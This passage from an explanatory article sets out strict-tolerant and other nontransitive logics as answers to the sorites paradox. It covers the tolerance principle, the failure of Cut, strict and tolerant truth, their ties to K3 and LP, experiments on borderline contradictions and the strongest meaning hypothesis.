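# Strict-Tolerant and Nontransitive Logics of Vagueness

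## The sorites paradox and the principle of tolerance

Strict-tolerant logic is a system for reasoning with vague words such as "tall", "bald" and "heap". Pablo Cobreros, Paul Égré, David Ripley and Robert van Rooij developed it around 2010 as an answer to the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle in which many small, seemingly harmless steps lead from an obvious truth to an obvious falsehood. It belongs to a small group of nontransitive logics, as do Elia Zardini's slightly older "tolerant logics". In these logics, each step of the paradox is valid, but an argument that chains valid steps together can be invalid.

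Histories usually trace the sorites paradox to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the ancient Sceptics used the puzzle against the Stoics' claims to knowledge, and philosophers then took little interest in it until the late nineteenth century. Linguists, psychologists and economists now study it too. *From real analysis to the sorites paradox via reverse mathematics* (2025) notes that the name covers several distinct forms of argument.

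### One row of people, three arguments

A predicate is an expression, such as "is tall", that applies to some things and not to others. It is vague when no clear line separates the two groups. Van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness, tolerance and non-transitive entailment*, describes people lined up from tallest to shortest so that nobody can see a difference in height between neighbours. To put numbers on his example, suppose there are 501 people, ranging from 200 cm to 150 cm, each a millimetre shorter than the one before. Such a row is a sorites series, which means that its members are ordered along the dimension that decides whether the predicate applies, neighbours barely differ, and the predicate is clearly true of the first member and clearly false of the last.

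An argument has premises, the statements it starts from, and a conclusion, the statement that someone draws from them. In the ordinary sense it is valid if the conclusion cannot be false while all the premises are true. The simplest way to write the paradox is as a run of single steps:

- Person 1 is tall.
- If person 1 is tall, then person 2 is tall.
- If person 2 is tall, then person 3 is tall.
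- (and so on, up to) If person 500 is tall, then person 501 is tall.
- Therefore, person 501 is tall.

The argument uses only *modus ponens*, which lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". Each of the 500 conditional premises seems clearly true, yet the conclusion is that someone whose height is 150 cm is tall. We can't simply accept this conclusion, because the same reasoning also works in the other direction, from the premise that person 501 is not tall to the conclusion that person 1 is not tall. Anyone who accepted both arguments would have to hold that everybody in the row is tall and that nobody is.

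The 500 conditionals all rest on one general thought, and the argument becomes shorter if that thought is itself a premise. This is the tolerance principle: if *x* is P, and *y* is similar to *x* in the respects that matter for P, then *y* is P. The word "tolerance" in this sense comes from Crispin Wright's work of the 1970s. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2012), in *Tolerant, Classical, Strict*, write the principle as

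∀x∀y ((P(x) ∧ x ∼ₚ y) → P(y)),

where ∀ stands for "for every", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then", and x ∼ₚ y for "*x* and *y* are too close to matter for P". From this one premise, the facts about which neighbours are similar, and the tallness of person 1, all 500 steps follow.

The similarity relation is reflexive (everything is similar to itself) and symmetric (if *x* is similar to *y*, then *y* is similar to *x*), but it need not be transitive. *x* can be similar to *y* and *y* to *z* even though *x* and *z* are not similar. The standard illustration, which van Rooij adopts, comes from R. Duncan Luce's 1956 work on indifference in economics. A coffee drinker does not care whether the coffee contains 100 or 101 grains of sugar, or 101 or 102, and so on up to 5,000, but probably does care whether it contains 100 or 5,000. In the row of people, if height differences of up to 2 cm are too small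 to notice, then person 1 (200 cm) is similar to person 16 (198.5 cm), who is similar to person 31 (197 cm), but persons 1 and 31 differ by 3 cm and look different.

The puzzle remains even though resemblance is not transitive, because the argument requires only that neighbours resemble each other, which they do, and not that person 1 resemble person 501. In nontransitive logics, the relation between premises and conclusions is also not transitive.

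The paradox can also be stated without "if". Zardini (2008), in *Living on the Slippery Slope*, formulates tolerance using only "not" and "and": for no two neighbours is it the case that one is tall and the other is not. Suppose person 1 is tall. It is not the case that person 1 is tall and person 2 is not, so person 2 cannot fail to be tall, and the same reasoning continues down the row. Philosophers disagree about the meaning of "if", but this version shows that the paradox does not depend on it. It also makes it easy to see that, in classical logic, denying tolerance means accepting that some tall person in the row has a neighbour, a millimetre shorter, who is not tall. Classical logic derives the existence of such a pair from just the facts that person 1 is tall and that not everybody in the row is.

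Zardini adds a qualification for predicates that, unlike "tall", depend on more than one thing. Whether a man is bald depends on the number, thickness and arrangement of his hairs, so the principle of tolerance applies to a difference of one hair only if everything else stays the same.

### The rule that joins the steps

Here are two single steps of the argument, each written as a small argument of its own:

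- Person 1 is tall, and persons 1 and 2 are similar in height. Therefore, person 2 is tall.
- Person 2 is tall, and persons 2 and 3 are similar in height. Therefore, person 3 is tall.

The conclusion of the upper argument reappears as a premise of the lower one. It seems obvious that the two can be joined:

- Person 1 is tall, persons 1 and 2 are similar in height, and persons 2 and 3 are similar in height. Therefore, person 3 is tall.

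The longer argument omits the intermediate step "Person 2 is tall". The rule that permits this is Cut. If premises Γ validly yield A (written Γ ⊢ A), and A together with further premises Δ validly yields B (A, Δ ⊢ B), then Γ and Δ together validly yield B (Γ, Δ ⊢ B). A logic is transitive if valid arguments can always be joined in this way. Getting from person 1 to person 501 takes 500 tolerance steps and 499 uses of Cut, and we can call the whole procedure "chaining". The run of conditionals also depends on chaining, since each use of *modus ponens* after the first takes the previous result as a premise.

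This move fails in strict-tolerant logic and in Zardini's logics. The argument above uses "Person 2 is tall" both as a conclusion and as a premise. Classical logic has a single standard of truth for both roles, so there is no reason to distinguish them. In the nontransitive logics, premises must meet a higher standard than conclusions, so a sentence may meet the standard for a conclusion but not the one for a premise.

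The number of steps that can be chained together before validity can fail depends on the system. In van Rooij's original version, two steps can fail. If *a* is similar in height to *b*, and *b* to *c*, but *a* is noticeably taller than *c*, then "*a* is tall" entails "*b* is tall" and "*b* is tall" entails "*c* is tall", but "*a* is tall" does not entail "*c* is tall". On the strict-tolerant definition, three steps can fail, but Cobreros and colleagues prove that two always hold. Zardini considers an argument that starts from the premise that 0 is small, uses three conditionals to carry smallness from each number to the next, and concludes that 3 is small. He denies that the argument is valid, even though its conclusion is surely true, because more steps of the same kind would lead to the conclusion that a million is small.

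### Why tolerance is hard to give up

Giving up a rule as basic as Cut is drastic, and the obvious alternative is to give up tolerance. In *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, Graff (1997) gives an example in which a man of 100 pounds is thin and any thin man who gains an ounce stays thin, so the man will still be thin after gaining 400 pounds (6,400 ounces). Philosophers commonly agree, she writes, that the premise about the ounce must be rejected, but this does not yet solve the paradox, because anyone who rejects the premise must still explain why it looked so plainly true.

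Part of the reason lies in how people apply vague words. Wright pointed out that someone who obeys an order to pour out a heap of sand does not count grains, and he thought that a change too small to detect with a casual look could not affect whether "heap" applies. Zardini finds this suggestive but incomplete, because people can also judge by eye, in easy cases, whether something is within 1.171979 metres, even though that phrase has a sharp boundary. He therefore considers two orders given to a racing driver, one to slow down if an animal is close enough to the track and the other to slow down if an animal is within 1.171979 metres of it. The first order is ordinary, but the second is absurd because a driver at speed has no assurance of being able to tell whether an animal is within that distance. He infers that for every case of "close enough", unlike the measured distance, someone can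 tell at a glance on at least some occasion whether it applies.

Zardini then supposes that one animal is not close enough and that another stands a nanometre nearer. On some occasion a driver can see that the farther animal is not close enough. No driver can ever see that one of two animals a nanometre apart is close enough and the other is not, so no driver can ever see that the nearer one is close enough. But if it were close enough, some driver on some occasion could see that it was. Hence it is not close enough either, and no boundary falls between them. The argument is weakest in assuming that every case can be settled by looking. A philosopher who believes in cases that nobody can settle will reject this assumption, and may add that drivers do not have those cases in mind. Zardini replies that he wants independent evidence that people ignore such cases for "close enough" and not for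 "within 1.171979 metres". The demand is fair, but the assumption still rests on how natural one order sounds.

Some differences are also too small to matter for what people do with a word. Wright observed that "child" and "adult" carry rights and duties, and that it would be unfair to treat people very differently because of trivial differences between them. Zardini makes a similar point about explanation. Sally may have left a man because he went bald, but she did not leave because the distances between his atoms fell within certain limits, and she would not have stayed had two atoms been a nanometre farther apart. If "bald" had a boundary that fine, the side he fell on would not help explain why she left. People must still sometimes draw a line in practice. If only some of the many people in a row receive a certain treatment, one of them will be the last to receive it. Zardini accepts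 this, but answers that people can be forced to act against their convictions without those convictions being wrong.

Zardini also points out that people extend what they learn to nearby cases. Anyone who is told that Bonn is very far from Berlin and knows that Cologne is very close to Bonn will conclude that Cologne is very far from Berlin. Anyone told that arriving at a certain time is arriving roughly on time will say the same of arriving a second later. The extension is safe if the starting information came from testimony, memory or perception, but not if it came from an earlier extension of the same kind. In his words, "only the unstretched truth is allowed to be stretched". Of the three considerations, this one bears most directly on Cut, since it supports a single step but counts against repeating it.

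The usual responses to the paradox, at least in their standard versions, accept the argument as valid and treat tolerance as the faulty premise. Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that the row contains a last tall person but that nobody can know which one it is. Supervaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. On this view, it is true that there is a last tall person, but it is not true of any particular person that he or she is the last. Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees and that tolerance is appealing because it is almost true.

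### The origin of the nontransitive approach

Van Rooij suggests that the idea of keeping tolerance while restricting how arguments can be joined may go back to a 1981 paper by Hans Kamp, and Zardini names a 1983 discussion by Rohit Parikh as an inspiration. Zardini developed the idea at length in his doctoral thesis at the University of St Andrews, submitted in November 2007. The thesis defends what he calls the naive theory of vagueness, on which a vague predicate has clear cases and clear non-cases but no sharp boundary between them. His article *A model of tolerance* (Zardini 2008) then presents a family of tolerant logics and shows that a suitable formulation of the naive theory is consistent in one of them.

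Strict-tolerant logic grew out of an attempt to understand this work. Van Rooij recalls that his central idea came to him during a talk by Zardini, whose construction he found rather involved and was trying to restate more simply in his own terms. He presented the result at a workshop in Pamplona in June 2009. Égré, who was there to comment on the paper, joined the project, and Cobreros and Ripley followed soon after. Their joint paper, "Tolerant, Classical, Strict", appeared online in November 2010 and in print in 2012. Van Rooij's own paper came out between those dates. His definition of validity required only that premises be classically true, but the joint work came to prefer the more demanding strict standard.

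According to van Rooij, many people had noticed that one can escape the paradox by giving up transitivity, but hardly anyone had seriously defended doing so. He attributes the lack of defenders to Michael Dummett's 1975 claim that the ability to chain inferences is essential to proof.

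## Strict, classical and tolerant truth

In the nontransitive logics, premises must meet a higher standard of truth than conclusions. Cobreros and colleagues define both standards using classical truth and the similarity relation. Someone is strictly tall if everybody who looks about as tall is tall, and tolerantly tall if somebody who looks about as tall is tall. Extending these definitions to whole sentences takes some care, mostly because of the word "not".

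### The model

Logicians test arguments against models, simplified situations in which every sentence has a settled status. A model in the 2012 paper has three parts. The first is the domain, the set of things under discussion, such as the people in a row. The second is the interpretation, which gives each name a bearer in the domain and each predicate P a set of members, called its classical extension. Everything in the domain is either in this set or outside it. The third is a similarity relation for each predicate.

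Similarity is defined from what Luce called a semi-order, a relation of noticeable difference. The simplest semi-order combines a measurement with a threshold, so that *x* is noticeably taller than *y* if *x* is taller by more than, for example, 2 cm. Two people are similar if neither is noticeably taller than the other. Noticeable difference is transitive, even though similarity is not. The model treats similarity as sharp, so any two people either are similar or are not.

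Cobreros and colleagues start their account of vagueness from a classical extension with a sharp edge. They motivate it with a story about a man called John, who must divide a group of people into the tall and the not tall with a single line. Someone then asks him about one person at a time and lets him adjust his verdicts. If a woman is just below his line, John may call her tall, because she looks like people he placed above it, or not tall, because he first placed her below it. He must call someone far below the line not tall. The classical extension records where John happened to draw his line, and the theory does not require that line to reveal what "tall" really means.

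A small example has ten cases in a row, each similar only to itself and its immediate neighbours. Only cases 1 to 5 are classically P.

### Why "not" switches standards

The most obvious definition of tolerant truth does not work. Suppose that a case is tolerantly P if something similar to it is classically P, and that "not", "and" and "every" work as they do in classical logic, so "not A" is tolerantly true exactly when A is not tolerantly true. Then cases 1 to 6 are tolerantly P, since case 6 is similar to case 5. Case 7 is not, because neither it nor its neighbours, 6 and 8, are classically P. The definition therefore only moves the failure of the tolerance principle by one place, from between cases 5 and 6, where it fails classically, to between cases 6 and 7.

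The proposed definition also treats "P" and "not P" unequally. Five cases are classically P and five are classically not P, but under this definition six are tolerantly P and only four (cases 7 to 10) are tolerantly not P. A more relaxed standard should make both descriptions easier to apply, as it did when John could call the same woman tall or not tall.

Van Rooij's solution was to define tolerant truth together with a stricter counterpart and to let "not" switch between them. The full definition is:

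- "*a* is P" is strictly true if everything similar to *a* is classically P. It is tolerantly true if something similar to *a* is classically P.
- "Not A" is strictly true if A is not even tolerantly true. It is tolerantly true if A is not strictly true.
- "A and B" is strictly true if A and B are both strictly true, and tolerantly true if both are tolerantly true.
- "Every *x* is such that A" is strictly true if A is strictly true of every member of the domain, and tolerantly true if A is tolerantly true of every member.

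The other logical words are defined from these. "A or B" abbreviates "not (not A and not B)", and "if A, then B" abbreviates "not (A and not B)".

Because "not" switches between the strict and tolerant standards, so does "if". The conditional "if A, then B" is tolerantly true unless "A and not B" is strictly true, which requires that A be strictly true and B not even tolerantly true. Strict truth is more demanding for the conditional, since it requires B to be strictly true if A is even tolerantly true.

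The tolerance principle is now tolerantly true in every model. Suppose that *x* is strictly P and that *y* is similar to *x*. Then everything similar to *x* is classically P, including *y*. Since *y* is similar to itself, something similar to *y* is classically P, so *y* is tolerantly P. The step from case 6 to case 7 is no longer a counterexample, because case 6 is not strictly P.

### The ten cases

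Applying the definition to the ten cases gives the following results.

| Cases | Classically P | Strictly P | Tolerantly P | Tolerantly not P | Strictly not P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 7–10 | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Case 5 is similar to cases 4, 5 and 6. Case 6 is not classically P, so case 5 is not strictly P, which makes "case 5 is not P" tolerantly true. But case 5 is also tolerantly P, since it is classically P and similar to itself. Both halves of the contradiction "case 5 is P and case 5 is not P" are tolerantly true, so the whole sentence is too, but it is neither classically nor strictly true. The sentence "case 5 is P or case 5 is not P" is classically and tolerantly true but not strictly true.

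Cases 5 and 6 are the borderline cases, since they are tolerantly P but not strictly P. This is equivalent to being tolerantly both P and not P, and to being strictly neither. Because everything is similar to itself, whatever is strictly P is classically P, and whatever is classically P is tolerantly P. Cobreros and colleagues prove that the same ordering holds for sentences of any complexity.

Borderline cases in this model never occur alone. If something is borderline, it is similar to something on the other side of the classical boundary, and since similarity is symmetric, that thing is borderline as well. The number of borderline cases depends on how much two things can differ and still count as similar. In the row of 501 people, suppose that persons 1 to 200 are classically tall and that people are similar if their heights differ by at most 2 cm. Then persons 1 to 180 are strictly tall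 and persons 1 to 220 are tolerantly tall, which leaves 40 borderline cases, with heights from 182 cm down to 178.1 cm.

### The three-valued version

Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2015), in *Vagueness, truth and permissive consequence*, do without the classical extension and give every sentence one of three values: 1, 1/2 or 0. A sentence is strictly true if its value is 1 and tolerantly true if its value is 1 or 1/2. The values of complex sentences follow the "strong" rules of the logician Stephen Kleene. The value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A. "A and B" takes the lower of its two values, and "A or B" takes the higher. "If A, then B" has the same value as "not A or B", which gives this table:

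| If A, then B | B is 1 | B is 1/2 | B is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A is 1** | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **A is 1/2** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **A is 0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the ten-case example, "is P" has the value 1 for cases 1 to 4, 1/2 for cases 5 and 6, and 0 for cases 7 to 10. The contradiction "case 5 is P and case 5 is not P" has the value 1/2, so it is again tolerantly true. Even "if case 5 is P, then case 5 is P" has the value 1/2, so it is not strictly true.

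The rules still need a condition connecting similarity with P. The 2015 paper counts two things as similar with respect to P exactly when their values for P differ by less than 1. Read literally, this makes case 5, with value 1/2, similar to both case 1, with value 1, and case 10, with value 0. In a footnote, the authors say they would rather keep only half of the condition, so that similar things never have the values 1 and 0, but things with close values need not be similar. *Tolerance and degrees of truth* (Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, 2022) adopts this weaker form. It is enough for the tolerance principle, because if *x* has the value 1 and *y* is similar to *x*, then *y* cannot have the value 0 and so is at least tolerantly P.

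The two versions differ slightly. As Cobreros and colleagues point out, the 2012 model distinguishes four statuses, because case 5 is classically P and case 6 is not. The three-valued version gives both cases the value 1/2, so it does not distinguish them. It also allows a row to have only one borderline case, between a case with value 1 and a case with value 0. A strictly P case can then be two steps away from one that is not even tolerantly P, which cannot happen in the 2012 model.

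### Two older logics

Logicians had already used Kleene's three values in two other logics. In K3, an argument is valid if its conclusion has the value 1 whenever all its premises do. In the Logic of Paradox (LP), which Graham Priest introduced in 1979, an argument is valid if its conclusion has a value above 0 whenever all its premises do. Cobreros and colleagues prove that, in a language with no words for similarity or identity, K3 is exactly the logic that preserves strict truth and LP is exactly the logic that preserves tolerant truth.

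The easy direction of the proof starts from a model with a similarity relation and assigns 1 to individuals that are strictly P, 0 to those that are not tolerantly P, and 1/2 to the rest. The other direction starts from a three-valued model and replaces each individual with two copies that are similar only to themselves and each other. If the individual had the value 1, both copies are classically P, and if it had the value 0, neither is. If it had the value 1/2, one copy is classically P and the other is not, which makes both borderline.

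The match fails once the language can express identity. In a world with only one thing, the 2012 model cannot have borderline cases, since a borderline case needs another, similar thing on the other side of the line, but K3 and LP can give that one thing the value 1/2. The match also fails when the language gains a word for similarity, and this failure matters more for vagueness. Simply adding such a word to LP allows two "similar" things to have the values 1 and 0, so the tolerance principle can be false.

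K3 has no logical truths, not even "if A, then A". LP keeps all the logical truths of classical logic but loses *modus ponens*. For instance, in the ten-case example, "case 6 is P" and "if case 6 is P, then case 7 is P" both have the value 1/2, but "case 7 is P" has the value 0. Strict-tolerant logic avoids both losses by counting an argument as valid if its conclusion is at least tolerantly true whenever its premises are strictly true.

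The three approaches also read the middle value differently. Supporters of LP usually take a borderline sentence to be both true and false, and supporters of K3 take it to be neither. In 2012, the strict-tolerant authors instead described separate notions of truth, each of which either applies to a sentence or does not. The 2015 paper offers a reading with one notion of truth but two grades of assertion. People can assert a sentence strictly if they have non-arbitrary grounds for it, and tolerantly if their grounds contain something arbitrary, for instance because there are equally good grounds for asserting the opposite.

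How the value 1/2 is interpreted affects the reply to an objection from Nicholas Smith, who defends a theory with infinitely many degrees of truth. Smith holds that similar cases should have very similar degrees of truth, and argues that no single middle value could be very close to both truth and falsity. Cobreros and colleagues answer that grey can be very close to both black and white if "grey" covers the whole range of shades between them. If 1/2 marks an overlap, where people may give either verdict, a case with the value 1 and a neighbour with the value 1/2 can still receive the same verdict. Cobreros and colleagues concede that this answer is unavailable to anyone who thinks 1/2 requires its own verdict, such as "indeterminate".

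### Truth on some or all ways of drawing the line

Strict truth resembles supervaluationist truth, and tolerant truth resembles subvaluationist truth, but only for sentences without "and" or "or". Supervaluationists require a sentence to be true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, while subvaluationists require only one such way. Strict truth likewise involves "every", and tolerant truth involves "some".

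Suppose there are three acceptable places to draw the line in the row of ten, namely after case 4, after case 5 and after case 6. "Case 5 is P" is true on two of these and "case 5 is not P" is true on the other, so a subvaluationist accepts both. But no line makes "case 5 is P and case 5 is not P" true, so the subvaluationist rejects the conjunction. "Case 5 is P or case 5 is not P" is true wherever the line goes, so a supervaluationist accepts it but neither of its parts. Strict and tolerant truth are instead evaluated part by part, so the conjunction is tolerantly true and the disjunction is not strictly true.

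The tolerance principle shows the same contrast. *Tolerance and mixed consequence in a super/sub-valuationist setting* (Cobreros, Egre and colleagues, 2010) presents a nontransitive logic that uses these two notions in place of strict and tolerant truth and validates every single tolerance step. Wherever the line falls, however, it separates some pair of neighbours, so the general principle is false on every way of drawing the line, even though each instance is true on some way. In strict-tolerant logic, the general principle is tolerantly true along with its instances. Cobreros, Egre and colleagues do not treat this difference as decisive. But the two approaches also predict different things about what people will say of borderline cases, and psychologists and philosophers can test those predictions.

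### What people say about borderline cases

If the strict-tolerant account describes how people use vague words, at least some people should agree that a man of borderline height is "tall and not tall", and they should agree more readily than they would for a clear case. Three studies from around the time of the 2012 paper bear on this prediction.

Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, showed 149 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina a slide with seven pairs of shapes, each consisting of a circle and a square. In Pair A the circle was as far from the square as the slide allowed. It moved closer from pair to pair until, in Pair G, the two touched. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, on a scale from 1 ("Disagree") to 7 ("Agree"). The students were divided at random among four sentences:

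- The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square.
- The circle both is and isn't near the square.
- The circle neither is near the square nor isn't near the square.
- The circle neither is nor isn't near the square.

Average agreement was low at both ends and highest in between, peaking at 4.1 for Pair C. The students disagreed about which pair was the best example, which pulled the averages down, so the averages alone make people look more undecided about borderline contradictions, or more inclined to regard them as half true, than their individual ratings suggest. When Ripley looked at the highest rating each student gave to any pair, the most common was 7, and most were 6 or 7. Seventy-six of the 149 students gave ratings that rose to a peak somewhere in the middle and then fell. Only 14 gave every pair a 1, as we would expect from people who think no contradiction is ever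 even slightly true.

Another possible explanation is that the students silently changed what they meant by "near" halfway through a sentence, and so never agreed to a real contradiction. But the shorter sentence "both is and isn't near the square" contains the word only once, and its ratings also rose and fell. This is evidence against the view that "near" changes its meaning as "you" does when a speaker turns to someone else, though it does not rule out subtler shifts of context. Ripley concluded that two explanations fitted the results best, one on which the students were not really agreeing with a contradiction and one on which they were agreeing with a true contradiction.

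Sam Alxatib and Jeff Pelletier showed participants a drawing of five men labelled with their heights. According to Cobreros and colleagues, participants answered "true", "false" or "can't tell" to whether each man was tall, not tall, "tall and not tall", and "neither tall nor not tall". For the man of middle height, 5 feet 11 inches (about 180 cm), 44.7% judged "tall and not tall" true and 53.9% judged "neither" true. Both figures were significantly higher than for the other men. More than half of the participants did not accept the contradiction, but the share who did is far above what one would expect if people treated it as plainly false.

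Of the participants who accepted "tall and not tall", 64.7% also accepted "neither tall nor not tall", and of those who accepted "neither", 53.7% also accepted "both". On the strict-tolerant definitions, the two descriptions are equivalent at every standard, because "neither tall nor not tall" amounts to "not tall, and not not tall". People who followed the definitions and kept to one standard would therefore accept both descriptions or reject both. Cobreros and colleagues suggest that many participants took "neither" to mean that the man was not strictly tall and not strictly not tall. They may well be right, but the basic definitions do not include that reading.

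Phil Serchuk, Ian Hargreaves and Richard Zach obtained a much less favourable result. They told participants, without showing pictures, that a woman called Susan was "somewhere between women who are clearly rich and women who are clearly non-rich". Participants could answer "true", "false", "both", "neither", "partially true" or "don't know". More than 55% judged "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" false, and only about 19% judged it true. The researchers concluded that people tend to respect the law that no contradiction is true, even in borderline cases.

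Cobreros and colleagues reply that the longer list of answers makes the results hard to compare, and that people may be more willing to accept a contradiction about something they can see than about something they only read about. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither study separated the two factors. Cobreros and colleagues also note that 39% of participants in the Susan study judged "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" to be false. This is a problem for classical logic, supervaluationism and subvaluationism, which all make the sentence true. Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that many people do not reason classically about borderline cases. They give weaker evidence that people accept borderline contradictions in general, since acceptance fell sharply when the question changed.

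*Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use* reports later experiments that bear on the idea that borderline cases resemble cases on both sides. In one, participants working through a gradual series stopped applying the predicate at different points in the borderline area. In another, participants' verdicts on a borderline item depended on how closely it resembled the clear cases and the clear non-cases in the series. Both results fit the story about John quite well.

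Researchers have also explained the acceptance of borderline contradictions without strict and tolerant truth. Égré proposed in 2017 that people represent magnitudes such as height with some random noise and compare them with a personal criterion. From this he derives how often people accept "tall and not tall" compared with "tall" and "not tall" alone. Blutner, Pothos and Bruza model the same kind of data with the mathematics of quantum probability in *A quantum probability perspective on borderline vagueness*. The experimental pattern supports the strict-tolerant account but does not rule out these alternatives.

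### The strongest meaning hypothesis

In Alxatib and Pelletier's study, 32.4% of the people who accepted "tall and not tall" of the middle man judged both "tall" and "not tall" false of him, while only 2.9% judged both true. The larger group accepted a conjunction but rejected each of its parts, which no single standard of truth can explain. If "tall" and "not tall" are both tolerantly true of the man, these participants should have accepted each part, and if he is strictly neither, they should have rejected the conjunction.

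Cobreros and colleagues explain it by supposing that people change standards from sentence to sentence according to the strongest meaning hypothesis. Under this rule, hearers choose the strongest meaning that could be true. The rule comes from work by Mary Dalrymple and other linguists on the phrase "each other". Hearers normally take "The children followed each other" to mean that every child followed another child. If the speaker adds "into the church", this is impossible because someone had to go in first, so hearers choose a weaker meaning.

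A strict reading of a vague sentence is stronger than a classical one, which is stronger than a tolerant one. Hearers should therefore read a vague sentence strictly if it could be strictly true in some situation, and use a weaker reading otherwise. For sentences that do not mention similarity, hearers choose only between the strict and tolerant readings, because any such sentence that can be classically true can also be strictly true.

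This explains the strange finding. "He is tall" could be strictly true of someone, so people read it strictly and reject it for the middle man, who is not strictly tall. They reject "He is not tall" for the corresponding reason. "He is tall and not tall" could never be strictly true, so they read it tolerantly and accept it. The same rule explains why so many people rejected "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich". It could be strictly true of somebody, so they take it as a substantive claim that Susan is clearly rich or clearly not rich. The rule also suggests why the tolerance principle seems true. In a row that begins with a tall person and ends with someone who is not tall, the principle cannot be strictly true, so a cooperative hearer reads it tolerantly.

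The fit is good, but it is not independent confirmation, because Alxatib and Pelletier had already explained their findings in much the same way. They gave vague predicates a strong and a weak interpretation and supposed that speakers normally intend the strong one. Cobreros and colleagues acknowledge this earlier account and add a precise definition of the two interpretations and of how they combine in longer sentences.

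Comparisons also raise a difficulty. Suppose that Fred and Bert are both borderline cases of "tall" and that Bert is slightly taller. "Fred is tall and Bert is not tall" is then tolerantly true, just as "case 6 is P and case 5 is not P" is in the row of ten, but it sounds quite wrong. The hypothesis partly explains why. The sentence could be strictly true of some pair of people, so hearers read it strictly and conclude that Fred is much taller than Bert, which is false. But if they can see that the two men are almost the same height, they can no longer read it strictly, and it seems they should read it tolerantly and accept it.

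Cobreros and colleagues answer that the speaker could have said "Bert is tall and Fred is not tall" instead, which can be true on a stronger reading. This works only if the classical line runs between the two men, because the alternative is then classically true. If the similarity relation reaches two places along the row of ten, for instance, cases 4 to 7 are borderline, but cases 4 and 5 are both classically P. "Case 5 is P and case 4 is not P" and the more sensible "case 4 is P and case 5 is not P" are then both only tolerantly true. The three-valued version has no classical reading, so there the answer never works for two borderline cases.

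In *Acceptable Contradictions* (2013), Alxatib, Peter Pagin and Uli Sauerland objected that the hypothesis gives some sentences with "or" the wrong meaning. Suppose that Bert is borderline tall and clearly not rich, and someone says, "Either Bert is tall and not tall, or he is rich." This sentence would be strictly true if Bert were clearly rich, so under the hypothesis hearers read all of it strictly. But "tall and not tall" is never strictly true, so on this reading the sentence means only that Bert is clearly rich, which is false. Yet anyone who accepts "Bert is tall and not tall" should surely accept the longer sentence too. Alxatib, Pagin and Sauerland therefore based their explanation on what the sentences mean rather than on how hearers choose among readings. Their proposal is close to fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth, but the degree of a sentence with "and" or "or" depends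 on more than the actual degrees of its parts.

*Pragmatic Interpretations of Vague Expressions* (2015) replies by keeping the explanation in terms of how hearers choose among readings, but basing the rule on a richer account of meaning. The sentence about Bert can be true either because he is tall and not tall or because he is rich. If hearers look for the strongest reading of each possibility separately, they can take "tall and not tall" tolerantly and "rich" strictly, and the sentence comes out true of Bert, as it should. The original rule was attractive partly because it was so simple, needing only the strict, classical and tolerant readings of the whole sentence. To handle "or", hearers must also keep track of the different ways a sentence could be true.

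## How strict-tolerant logic validates each step but not the chain

Strict, classical and tolerant truth apply to single sentences. The sorites paradox is an argument, so solving it also requires an account of which conclusions follow from which premises. With three standards of truth, validity can be defined in several ways, because the premises and the conclusion need not meet the same standard.

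### Nine kinds of validity

In their 2012 paper, Cobreros and colleagues examine all nine ways to choose one of three standards for premises and one for conclusions. Each choice defines a relation between premises and conclusions. An argument is valid under that relation if, in every model where all the premises meet the premise standard, at least one conclusion meets the conclusion standard. A relation is "mixed" if its two standards differ. Strict-tolerant logic, or ST, is the mixed relation with strict premises and tolerant conclusions.

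A counterexample to an argument is a model in which the premises meet their standard and the conclusion does not meet its standard. Raising the premise standard or lowering the conclusion standard reduces the number of models that can be counterexamples. ST has the highest premise standard and the lowest conclusion standard, so any argument valid on one of the other eight relations is also valid in ST.

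For each relation, the table gives the logic it yields for arguments that mention neither similarity nor identity. It also gives the number of tolerance steps in a row that are valid in the 2012 models once the language has a word for similarity.

| Premises | Strict conclusion | Classical conclusion | Tolerant conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | K3; no steps | classical logic; one step | classical logic; two steps |
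| **Classical** | weaker than K3; no steps | classical logic; no steps | classical logic; one step |
| **Tolerant** | nothing valid; no steps | weaker than LP; no steps | LP; no steps |

In the row of ten cases, cases 1 to 4 are strictly P, cases 1 to 5 are classically P, and cases 1 to 6 are tolerantly P. If premises and conclusions must meet the same standard, a single step can fail, as it does from case 4 to 5 on the strict standard, from 5 to 6 on the classical one and from 6 to 7 on the tolerant one. Lowering the standard by one level between premise and conclusion allows one step, and lowering it by two allows two steps.

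The relations that instead raise the standard from premises to conclusion are very odd. If premises need only be classically true and conclusions must be strictly true, "case 5 is P" does not follow from itself. If premises need only be tolerantly true and conclusions must be strictly true, no argument is valid unless it mentions similarity or identity. A few trivial arguments that do mention them are valid, such as the argument from "*a* is similar to *b*" to "*b* is similar to *a*", because a similarity statement has the same status on every standard.

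### Why strict premises and tolerant conclusions

Cobreros and colleagues want a logic that makes the tolerance principle valid and preserves the usual ways of reasoning with "if". Using the tolerant standard for both premises and conclusions would achieve the first aim, because the tolerance principle is tolerantly true in every model and would therefore be a logical truth.

However, *modus ponens* would then fail, as it does in LP. If A is strictly true and "if A, then B" is tolerantly true, then B is tolerantly true. But if A is only tolerantly true, as "case 6 is P" is, B need not be tolerantly true. This blocks the paradox, but it also blocks the single step from *a* to a similar *b*. Cobreros and colleagues (2015) agree with Zardini that, without *modus ponens*, a tolerance principle stated with "if" loses its intended force. People who accept the principle expect to be able to apply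 it to particular cases.

*Modus ponens* is valid again when its premises must be strictly true. If "if A, then B" is strictly true and A is at least tolerantly true, then B is strictly true. So if A and the conditional are both strictly true, B is strictly true, and therefore tolerantly true.

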